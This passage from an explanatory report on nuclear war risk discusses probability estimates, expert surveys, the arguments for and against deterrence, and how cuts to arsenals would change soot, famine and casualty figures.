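| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

*Estimates from Barrett and colleagues for a US or Russian launch in response to a false warning.*

The weakest input is the chance that a leader who received a convincing false alarm would fire. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case of an alarm reaching that stage. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a US submarine missile, and President Boris Yeltsin decided not to respond. The model starts from the same assumption as Laplace's rule. Under that rule, one case without a launch implies a one in three chance that the next leader would fire, which is a very high estimate to draw from that evidence.

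If false alarms are rarer than the researchers assumed, operators have also dismissed fewer of them, so the same method gives a higher chance that they would fail to dismiss the next one. The researchers accept that some inputs are probably too high, but point out that the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail. The alarm data are now more than forty years old. The fault tree is therefore better for comparing sources of danger than for giving a reliable total. It suggests, for example, that ordinary false alarms are a much greater danger than terrorists setting off a war between the two countries.

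### Asking experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates by 110 nuclear specialists, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the specialists, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. Estimates varied widely within each group, and the middle half of the specialists ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

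The table compares these results with three older surveys: US senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of 79 security specialists, a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Estimate | What counts | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% |
| Laplace's rule, 1946–2025 | Any use of nuclear weapons in war | 1.2% |
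| Barrett and colleagues, median | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | A weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.61% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.54% |
| 2008 survey | A war kills at least 1 million people | 0.39% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
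| 2022 tournament, experts | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.05% |

*Survey figures from 80,000 Hours and Williams and colleagues. The yearly chances for the 2024 survey spread its totals evenly over 21 years.*

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in definition. The Lugar survey gives the highest figure, but 79 per cent of its respondents expected the attackers to be terrorists, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the design of the questions raised the answers. In the 2022 tournament, experts judged that a nuclear weapon killing a thousand people was between five and six times as likely as a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity.

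The groups in the 2024 survey also disagreed about whether a nuclear strike was more likely to be deliberate or inadvertent. The median specialist gave a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate strike by 2030 and a 1.3 per cent chance of an inadvertent one. The median superforecaster gave 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. Both groups' estimates for an inadvertent strike were far below the fault tree's median of 0.9 per cent a year, which adds up to about 5 per cent over the same period for the United States and Russia alone.

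After a deliberate strike by 2030, the median specialist would quadruple their forecast of the chance of a catastrophe by 2045. Even that higher forecast leaves a good chance that a strike would not lead to 10 million deaths. Most participants would also raise their forecasts after fighting between Russia and NATO or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An accidental explosion would not change the median forecast, and about 15 per cent of participants would lower theirs because they thought the shock might push governments to act.

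Like the forecasts of extinction, these are guesses that no past record can test. Most of the participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. About a third gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons, but the researchers removed those answers.

The Carnegie Endowment found even greater disagreement when it asked about particular crises. Thirty-six experts at three workshops in 2024 considered hypothetical clashes between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance that each stage of escalation would lead to the next. The stages included more deaths, a nuclear alert and, finally, a nuclear strike on a US state. In one scenario involving China, the highest estimate for such a strike was about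 10²⁰ times the lowest.

Much of the spread in the experts' estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of escalation at each of five stages gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who sees a 1 per cent chance at each stage gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold difference at each stage becomes a 100,000-fold difference overall. The smallest estimates probably all mean "almost impossible", but the experts also disagreed about which sequence of events was most likely, which multiplication doesn't explain. About two thirds of their answers implied that a war would be more likely to stop after the first nuclear use than to keep escalating.

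The more recent *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) polled 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries, and 22 per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, not the probability that it will happen. If every respondent had put the chance at 40 per cent, perhaps none would have said they expected it.

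### Whether war is certain in the long run

Even a small yearly chance becomes large if it lasts long enough. If the chance of war is p every year, the chance of at least one war in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Bunn uses this argument to show that even a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year should worry us. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* applies it to a yearly chance of about 0.092 per cent, taken from early results of the survey by Williams and colleagues, which would mean about a 9 per cent chance over a century. Any constant yearly chance above zero does make war almost certain eventually, but at 0.1 per cent a year that would take thousands of years.

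Uncertainty about p also lowers the estimated chance of war over a century. If the annual chance were constant at 1.2 per cent, the chance of a war within a century would be about 71 per cent. Laplace's rule gives only 55 per cent, because it allows for the true annual chance being much lower than 1.2 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that the chance stays the same. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and a fourth is now hard to imagine. If the chance of nuclear war changes from year to year, the total becomes:

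1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent in the first year and then falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, it halves about every 34 years. The yearly chances never add up to more than 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, however long the world lasts. The total chance of war is about 35 per cent in the first century and only 39 per cent over all time. If the yearly chance instead falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, the total over all time is 18 per cent.

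The yearly chance of nuclear war has to fall fast enough to stop the total chance from approaching certainty. If the yearly chance is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second and so on, it shrinks towards zero, yet the total reaches 50 per cent after a century and 91 per cent after a thousand years. The total keeps rising towards certainty because the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

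The reply therefore refutes the claim that war is inevitable, but it does not show that the danger is falling. The last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty has ended and several arsenals are growing, so there is little sign of a steady decline. Most of the danger may also be concentrated in a few weeks of crisis. If Kennedy's guess was right, the Cuban missile crisis alone carried as much risk as 40 years at 1 per cent a year. Lasting safety would then depend on making such crises rarer or less dangerous, whatever the chance of war in a calm year.

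### What close calls prove

Some people see the close calls as evidence of luck, and others as evidence that the safeguards work. The US alarm data that Barrett and colleagues used support the second view. From 1977 to 1983, sensors produced 999 warnings that operators had to assess. Only six went on to the next stage, at which a second type of sensor usually seems to confirm the attack, and none is known to have reached the point of a decision by the president.

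But those were mostly years without a major crisis, and the checks were weaker in a crisis. US commanders relied on satellites, radar and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and signs of attack from any two of these could convince them that an attack was under way. If intelligence already pointed to war, a single faulty sensor could have been enough. Commanders also worried that a sensor failure might be sabotage, so in a crisis they could treat a breakdown as a sign of attack. A thousand harmless alarms in calm years are therefore weak evidence that the next alarm in a crisis like that of October 1962 would be harmless too.

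The number of close calls matters less than how close each one came. Ten incidents that each had a 50 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war would have left the world only a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding one. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the world would have had a 35 per cent chance of avoiding war. The absence of war is thus a reason to doubt the most frightening accounts, some of which also have weak sources. A former US missile technician says that crews on Okinawa received a mistaken order to fire in 1962, but others dispute this and the government has released no records of it. Secrecy, however, leads to undercounting, since the United States stopped publishing its false alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

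Learning from survival has a further problem. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, nobody could look back on one. Anyone alive to check would find no nuclear war in the past, whether the danger had been high or low, so on this view they can learn nothing about the danger from its absence.

How much this matters depends on how many people would survive a war. Someone who at first thinks a yearly chance of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent equally plausible should normally lower their confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 33 per cent after eighty years without a nuclear war. If any war would have killed everyone, a full correction for survivorship leaves their confidence at 50 per cent. If half of humanity would have survived, the same correction gives 39 per cent. Some philosophers reject the correction altogether, because people were more likely to be alive to ask the question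 if the danger was low.

The bias is likely to be modest, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. It hardly affects the evidence about smaller wars. If a state had used a few nuclear weapons on a battlefield in the past eighty years, nearly everyone would still be here to know about it.

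## The case for keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent

Governments with nuclear weapons usually credit deterrence with preventing both nuclear war and a third world war of any kind over the past eighty years. If they are right, the arsenals that make a catastrophe possible also prevent the wars most likely to lead to one. The argument is strong when the threat is an all-out attack on a nuclear state, but weaker for smaller attacks or attacks on its allies.

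### Why an attack would not pay

The argument starts from three premises. Leaders want their country and their own rule to survive, the victim of an attack would still have weapons to strike back with, and the attacker believes that the victim might use them. If all three hold, an attack would cost more than it could gain. In symbols, it does not pay when:

s × u × L > G

Defenders of deterrence think that a doubtful threat can still work, because the attacker would lose so much if the victim retaliated. Suppose an attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain from attacking. If there is a 90 per cent chance that enough of the victim's weapons survive, and only a 10 per cent chance that the victim then uses them, the attacker's expected loss is still nine times the gain.

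By the same formula, deterrence is likely to fail when L or u is small. A leader who expects to lose power anyway has less to lose, so L is small. If the attack is too minor to justify mass killing, u is close to zero. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although the United States, Israel and Britain all had nuclear weapons at the time. Defenders of deterrence reply that none of these attackers set out to destroy a nuclear state.

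### Threats that leave something to chance

Schram (2025) points out in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that deliberately launching a nuclear attack on an opponent able to retaliate would be suicidal for a state whose existence is not at stake. Both sides know this, so a threat to launch such an attack over a border dispute is hard to believe.

The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this problem in 1959. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers roped together and arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in before that happens. Similarly, a government can threaten to start or continue a conventional fight that might get out of control. It then accepts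 a growing risk of nuclear war without having to choose to start one.

Schram turned this idea into a model in which a conventional war can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange:

chance that the war turns nuclear = n/(n + c), where c = α/[p(1 − p)]

Here n is the rate at which accidents and misjudgements lead to a nuclear exchange, c is the rate at which wars end conventionally, p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly such wars end in general. An evenly matched war lasts longest, which leaves the most time for an accident or misjudgement to turn it nuclear. If an evenly matched war has a 10 per cent chance of turning nuclear, a war that one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning has only about a 4 per cent chance of doing so.

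States that fear escalation may fight harder to end a war sooner. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly. The model is based on the assumption that a long war is more dangerous than a sudden, overwhelming attack. That might not be true if the losing side thought its nuclear forces were in danger.

The nuclear threat deters only because the danger is real. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model to find that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Reducing the risk that a conventional war turns nuclear could therefore make conventional wars more common.

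### Why survival matters more than matching numbers

A state with 100 warheads on submarines that the enemy cannot find has a stronger deterrent than a state with 1,000 warheads at a few bomber bases, because a surprise attack could destroy everything at the bases, while the submarines could still retaliate. The submarines could deter even an opponent with ten times as many weapons, since retaliation only has to do more damage than the attacker will accept. How many warheads must survive to do that much damage is disputed.

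Vulnerable forces are also dangerous in a crisis. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how two rational opponents could go to war because each fears the other will attack. If one side fears an attack and considers striking first, the other side, realising this, has more reason to strike first itself, which makes the original fear more justified. A second-strike force, which would survive an attack and could be used in reply, weakens this spiral because neither side gains much by striking first.

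A force that can survive an attack is also the defenders' main answer to the danger of error. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that such a force puts a country in a good position to deal with accidents and false alarms, because its leaders can wait to see whether the missiles are real. That is a good argument for submarines, but the United States and Russia both have submarines and still keep land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes.

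A second-strike force is hard to guarantee permanently, because opponents keep improving their weapons. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, notes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the United States has long accepted that Russia could retaliate after any attack, but has never said the same of China. Chinese leaders fear that an American first strike could destroy most of their weapons and that missile defences could stop the rest. According to Sood, China is expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it sees the United States as a threat.

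### Protecting allies

Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's threat to use its nuclear weapons to defend its allies. The United States makes this promise to the other NATO countries, Japan and South Korea. The promise is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on American cities, because keeping it would put those cities at risk to protect an ally. President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk losing New York to defend Paris, and France built its own weapons.

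Schelling argued that a country can deter an attack on an ally without promising a deliberate nuclear strike. American troops in West Germany might have been unable to stop a Soviet invasion, but fighting them would have raised the risk of a larger war. An August 2026 essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends the same approach for deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan while American commitments are in doubt.

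In Schram's model, nuclear danger makes an attack less attractive, but it also makes defending an ally less attractive. The protector may then need more conventional forces to convince others that it would fight. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, spent enormous sums on conventional forces throughout the Cold War, which suggests that neither trusted nuclear threats to deter an attack on their own.

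Defenders also claim that these guarantees keep allies from building their own nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea all have the industry to do so, and each new arsenal would put nuclear weapons under another set of leaders and create more chances for an accident. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Britain and France both built nuclear weapons while they were members of NATO. The political scientists Gartzke and Kroenig list guarantees among the many steps states take to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but see little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies affect it. The United States has also pressured allies, as it did to stop a South Korean weapons programme in the 1970s, so it is hard to tell how much the guarantees themselves achieved.

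### Whether nuclear weapons have kept the peace

The simplest test of deterrence compares pairs of countries with and without nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war fell steeply when both countries had them and rose when only one did. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely, a figure that Bell and Miller (2013) attributed to a computational error in the study they were checking.

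Their result removes some of the most impressive evidence for a nuclear peace, but it does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. There are few cases to learn from. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, 25 of which had no military conflict. Some pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies. The 13,813 pairs without nuclear weapons include many like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason to fight. Comparing these groups reveals little about what the United States and the Soviet Union would have done without the bomb.

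Studies of how other countries treat nuclear states give deterrence more support. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) re-examined Bell and Miller's evidence with methods that account for differences between pairs of states, and found that nuclear-armed states were less often the targets of military disputes. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence in crises between 1945 and 2000, although crises were about as common. Leaders seem to take more care with a nuclear-armed opponent, but this is a much smaller claim than that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war.

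The "long peace" after 1945 might also be due to chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes a test that Clauset first published in 2018. The test covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
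| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing changed after 1945. The wars began in the same years as the real ones, but each had a size drawn at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of these histories included a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The calm since 1940 is therefore quite ordinary for a world in which the danger of a large war has stayed the same. The post-war rate of large wars would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to be statistically convincing evidence of a change. Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years in an interview with Nautilus, and said that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten it.

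This result is a good reason not to treat the long peace as proof that deterrence works, but it is only weak evidence against deterrence. The test cannot rule out a moderate change, and it covers all wars between states, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Deterrence could have prevented a war between the superpowers without affecting the one between Iran and Iraq.

Other researchers do see a change. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort found that the clearest change came in 1965. Supporters of deterrence could point out that the Soviet Union was then building a force that might survive an American attack. However, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that place possible turning points in the 1830s, in 1910, around 1950 and in 1994. Because the proposed dates vary so widely, the timing is poor evidence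 of what caused the change.

Even if the peace is more than luck, there are several explanations for it besides nuclear deterrence. Trade gives countries more to lose from war, although Britain and Germany traded heavily before they fought in 1914. The Second World War showed how terrible even a conventional war would be, and Bell and Miller list the destruction such a war would cause, along with the distance between most nuclear states, among the reasons those states do not fight. But the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. American predominance may have discouraged challengers after the Cold War, but it explains less about the decades when the Soviet Union was a military equal.

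Nuclear weapons explain the peace between the superpowers better than these other explanations in one respect. Leaders in 1914 and 1939 could hope for a quick victory with bearable losses, but nobody can reasonably expect that from a war against a state with a second-strike force. Nuclear weapons probably made the superpowers more careful, but nobody can say how much of the peace would have survived without them.

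### Small wars under the nuclear shadow

If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting a limited war. The American strategist Glenn Snyder described this problem, later called the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. It matters for the case for deterrence because small wars can escalate. Three recent conflicts show that nuclear weapons can produce restraint but also permit violence.

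In spring 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights above an important Indian road near Kargil. Sood sees this as an attempt to change the border under the protection of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. More than 1,000 people died, but India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, the fighting did not spread beyond the mountains, and Pakistan withdrew after President Bill Clinton refused to support it. Pakistan has not tried to seize territory that way since.

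Scholars disagree about why India showed restraint. The Indian army chief at the time said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, a political scientist, argues that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons is a better explanation. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the question. The testimony about the crisis of 2001–02 is clearer. Nearly a million soldiers faced each other after an attack on India's parliament, but Indian troops did not cross the border. India's national security adviser later recalled being fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if they did.

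India was much less cautious in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, including two in cities in the Punjab heartland. Over the next three days both sides used drones and missiles, and India hit air bases across Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls this only the third case of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states, after the Chinese–Soviet clashes of 1969 and Kargil.

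Defenders of deterrence can point to the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which killed fewer than 200 people and reached a ceasefire on the fourth day. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the nuclear-risk think tank BASIC, suggests that each side trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation, and that a shared fear of nuclear war supported this trust. Other causes also limited the fighting. The Stimson Center thinks that pilots stayed on their own side of the border because each country took the other's air defences seriously, and that American diplomacy played a major role in ending the crisis.

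Critics worry more about the escalation in India's responses than about the death toll. India sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019 and attacked major air bases in 2025. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent these operations, nor did India's prevent the militant attacks that prompted them. Sood warns that the next conflict could start at a higher level of escalation, because Prime Minister Narendra Modi has promised to treat any further terrorist attack as an act of war.

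Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine resist its invasion. The United States and its main allies ruled out fighting Russia directly, though Sood notes that they had several reasons for this. Russia has not attacked NATO countries to stop them supplying weapons. That restraint supports the claim that nuclear states avoid fighting each other. But nuclear weapons also gave Russia some protection while it waged a large conventional war. The threats did not stop the arms deliveries, and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and fears for its existence, kept fighting.

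Ukraine is an imperfect example of the paradox because only one of the two armies belongs to a nuclear state. It better fits the pattern in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026), which added indirect conflicts to the usual data on wars and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. Studies that count only direct clashes may therefore have missed much of the violence between nuclear states.

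Bailo and Goldsmith tested the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons deter major war between rivals but encourage smaller conflicts. They compared each of three pairs of rivals with a weighted mix of similar pairs without nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, the mix was mostly Egypt–Israel and Greece–Turkey. After 1990, when Pakistan is thought to have become a nuclear power, India and Pakistan fought considerably more than their comparison. China and India did not fight considerably more than theirs, and conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than predicted, although there were only four years of data. India and Pakistan, the one pair that fits the paradox, are one of the two pairs scholars most often use to illustrate it, and an insurgency in Kashmir that began a few years earlier may have contributed to the fighting. The paradox looks like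 a real danger for some rivals, especially those with a bitter territorial dispute, but it does not hold for all nuclear rivals.

### Whether organisations can run deterrence safely

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. In his view, leaders with poor judgement or inaccurate information can still be deterred, as long as they can see that their country might be destroyed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents in the US nuclear forces, replied that nuclear weapons are controlled by military organisations rather than "states", and that these organisations have their own routines, interests and blind spots. He argued that officers may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, neglect to protect their own weapons, or hide mistakes, and that some accidents are inevitable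 in a system as complicated as a nuclear force.

Kargil gives each of them some support. Gerchicoff, who sides with Waltz, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting did not become a full-scale war. But Pakistani generals planned the operation without fully informing their prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and had begun preparing it months before he signed a peace declaration with India in February 1999. Waltz's theory assumes that somebody weighs the country's survival before acting, and Sharif learned the details too late to do so.

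The crisis of 2019 came closer to the kind of error that worries Sagan. After India's air strike, Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote that Indian officials believed Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved its weapons first. According to Pompeo, it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects that this account is somewhat exaggerated. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* also concludes that neither country has ever truly meant to signal that it was preparing to use nuclear weapons. That conclusion is less reassuring if each country can misread the other's intentions.

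Defenders answer that most errors would not lead to nuclear war. A leader whose force could survive a first strike can wait before responding, and the prospect of retaliation gives everyone a strong reason to check whether a warning is real. No false alarm or close call has led to a launch, which is consistent with this argument. Sagan objects that organisations may not build or operate their forces as the theory recommends. Thousands of warheads are still on high alert, which suggests that he is at least partly right.

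Irrational leaders are a harder problem, because the argument assumes that leaders want to survive. Waltz's supporters point to Mao Zedong. According to Good Authority, a politics website, American and Soviet leaders considered Mao so aggressive and fanatical that both governments thought about attacking China to stop it from getting the bomb. After China tested one in 1964, its foreign policy arguably became more cautious. Mao's case shows that alarming speeches are a poor guide to what a leader will do with nuclear weapons. It is less reassuring about a ruler who is losing a war and expects to die with the regime, because he would have little more to lose from retaliation.

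## How much smaller arsenals would limit the damage

If the chance of nuclear war stayed the same, fewer warheads would save lives, but usually not in proportion to the cut. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war with 89 per cent fewer explosions would still leave about half as many people without food. A cut also does little good unless it removes warheads that somebody would have fired at a city, and many warheads in today's stockpiles are in storage or have other targets.

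### Why harm falls more slowly than the number of warheads

An attacker trying to do the most damage would hit the most crowded districts first, so each further warhead would fall on a place with fewer people and less to burn. Toon's group, whose soot estimates are at the high end, assumes that fuel increases with population density. For one explosion, its method gives roughly:

tonnes of soot = km² burned × (0.18 × people per km² + 130)

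In this model, a 100 kt warhead burns about 87 km². Over a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, one warhead produces about 0.17 Tg of soot. By the thousandth target in the United States, the density has dropped to about 550 people per square kilometre, and a warhead produces only about 0.02 Tg.

The totals for a whole country follow the same pattern. An attack on Russian cities would produce almost 10 Tg of soot with 144 warheads and about 27 Tg with 1,100. Using 87 per cent fewer warheads would therefore reduce soot by only about 63 per cent. In this range, soot grows roughly with the square root of the number of warheads.

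Large attacks also hit many places more than once. Bush, Small and colleagues (1991) studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on 3,030 American military bases, refineries, harbours and other targets, with a 500 kt warhead for each. Many targets were so close together that they formed only 348 separate sites. The Soviet Union could have given up almost nine tenths of those warheads and still burned much the same area.

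Climate damage also levels off as soot increases, because extra soot has less sunlight left to block. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated 150 Tg and 50 Tg of smoke over the United States and Russia. The smaller amount, a third of the larger, caused about half as much cooling and half the loss of rain.

The smaller amount of smoke took 5.5 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting mass, compared with 4.6 years for the larger amount, because sunlight reached more of the smoke and lifted it higher. If this is right, cuts would make a nuclear winter milder but not much shorter.

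Finally, a famine that already threatens most of humanity cannot grow much larger. In Xia's estimates, each extra teragram of soot leaves about 61 million more people without food between 5 and 16 Tg, but only about 27 million more between 47 and 150 Tg.

### The effect of an 89 per cent cut

In three of the wars that Xia's group studied, all the warheads are 100 kt, so comparing these wars gives a rough idea of how the toll changes with the number of explosions.

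| Explosions | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food | People without food per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5,341 million | 1.2 million |
| 500 | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2,512 million | 5.0 million |
| 250 | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2,081 million | 8.3 million |

*Estimates from Xia and colleagues for the end of the second year. The last column divides the fourth by the first.*

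Cutting the number of explosions by 89 per cent, from 4,400 to 500, lowers the amount of soot by 69 per cent and the number of people without food by 53 per cent. A further cut to 250 explosions lowers the number of people without food by only another 17 per cent. Between 500 and 4,400 explosions, the number of people without food grows roughly with the cube root of the number of explosions, so halving the explosions lowers it by about a fifth.

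Cutting the number of explosions by 89 per cent would therefore lower the expected toll unless it made such a war more than about twice as likely.

The comparison is rough because the wars burn different cities. The largest war involves attacks on seven countries, while the other two are between India and Pakistan, where cities are more crowded and each warhead produces more soot in the model. But this probably does not distort the result much, because Toon's figures for Russia alone show a similar relation between warheads and soot.

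Yield matters as well as number. In Xia's estimates, 250 warheads on Indian and Pakistani cities leave 2.1 billion people without food if each is 100 kt, but 0.9 billion if each is 15 kt. Replacing each large warhead with a small one could therefore lower the toll about as much as removing nine tenths of the large ones. A treaty that only counts warheads would not limit their yields or targets. The Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020) calls for studies of which numbers, yields and targets would make a nuclear winter much less likely.

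All of this depends on the disputed amount of soot. The next table repeats the 89 per cent reduction with less of it.

| Soot | Harm counted | 4,400 explosions | 500 explosions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Xia's group assumes | People without food | 5.3 billion | 2.5 billion | 53% |
| A tenth as much | People without food | About 0.9 billion | About 0.25 billion | About 70% |
| Almost none | Direct deaths | 0.36 billion | 0.16 billion | 54% |

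*The middle row is an approximation from Xia's results for 5 and 16 Tg. The last row leaves out any famine due to the end of trade.*

The cut saves a larger share of the victims in the middle row because 15 Tg of soot is too little for the damage to level off. But it saves fewer people, about 0.6 billion instead of 2.8 billion, and only 0.2 billion if there is almost no soot. Someone who doubts that nuclear winter would happen still has good reason to want fewer warheads.

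### Why scrapping warheads may not prevent explosions

The United States and Russia could cut their stockpiles by more than half without giving up any weapon that is ready to fire. Of the 8,100 warheads available to them, about 4,530 are in storage. Destroying those would stop either country from quickly adding warheads to its missiles. But neither that nor scrapping retired warheads would do much to limit the damage from a war that began and ended within a day.

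A simple product shows what else matters:

explosions on cities = stockpile × share fired × share that hits cities

In the National Academies' scenario for a large war, the two countries fire about 25 per cent of their combined stockpile, and 20 per cent of those warheads explode in or near cities, for a total of 400 explosions there. If the stockpile were cut to 1,000 warheads and the shares stayed the same, there would be about 50.

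The shares might not stay the same, because a government with only a few hundred warheads has more reason to aim them at cities. As an invented example, suppose the two countries fired 60 per cent of the remaining 1,000 warheads and aimed 70 per cent of those at cities. Then 420 warheads would explode on cities, slightly more than before, despite an 88 per cent cut in the stockpile.

Even then, the smaller war would have far fewer explosions on or near the ground, so it would produce much less fallout. The cut would also rule out the worst wars, because leaders with 1,000 warheads could not change their plans and fire several thousand at cities, as they could with 8,100. Deep cuts therefore reduce the harm of the worst possible war more reliably than the harm of the most likely one.

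Aiming only at military targets would not necessarily spare cities. Bush's group assumed that the Soviet Union would not deliberately attack cities, yet the 3,030 warheads in its scenario destroyed half of America's urban area, because so many bases, ports and refineries are in or near towns.

### What past cuts achieved

The world's total inventory of nuclear weapons fell by 83 per cent between 1986 and 2026. It had already fallen to about a third of its peak by 2007, when Robock's group ran simulations and found that the remaining weapons could still cause a nuclear winter. The group estimated that using the whole arsenal would produce 150 Tg of smoke. In its simulation with that much smoke, nights stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine.

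In 1983 Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, two Soviet scientists, based their simulation on about the same amount of smoke, but from only a third of the arsenal of that time. Together, the two studies suggest that two decades of cuts had mainly removed surplus weapons. However, Robock's group chose 150 Tg partly to match earlier studies, without recalculating how much the world's cities would burn, which weakens this evidence. Toon's group made that calculation a year later and found that 4,400 warheads of 100 kt, about 6 per cent of the number in 1986, could produce 180 Tg of smoke if they all hit cities.

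The cuts were still worth making, because a war with tens of thousands of warheads could have struck many more towns and spread much more fallout. If the lowest soot estimates are right, these direct effects were always the main danger, and the cuts reduced the number of people a war would kill.

Further cuts could also do more to limit nuclear winter than past cuts, which had little effect on it. In the 1980s the superpowers had so many warheads that they could lose thousands and still burn every large city several times over. Stockpiles are now much closer to the point at which each cut would spare cities. By the estimates of Toon's and Xia's groups, going from 4,400 explosions to 500 would do more to limit a famine than going from 70,000 to 12,000.

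### When the attacker starves too

Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, argue that a Russian or American nuclear attack could be suicidal even with the smaller arsenals that New START allowed. Smoke from the victim's cities would ruin the attacker's harvests even if the victim never retaliated. The title plays on "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War idea that each superpower could destroy the other in reply to an attack.

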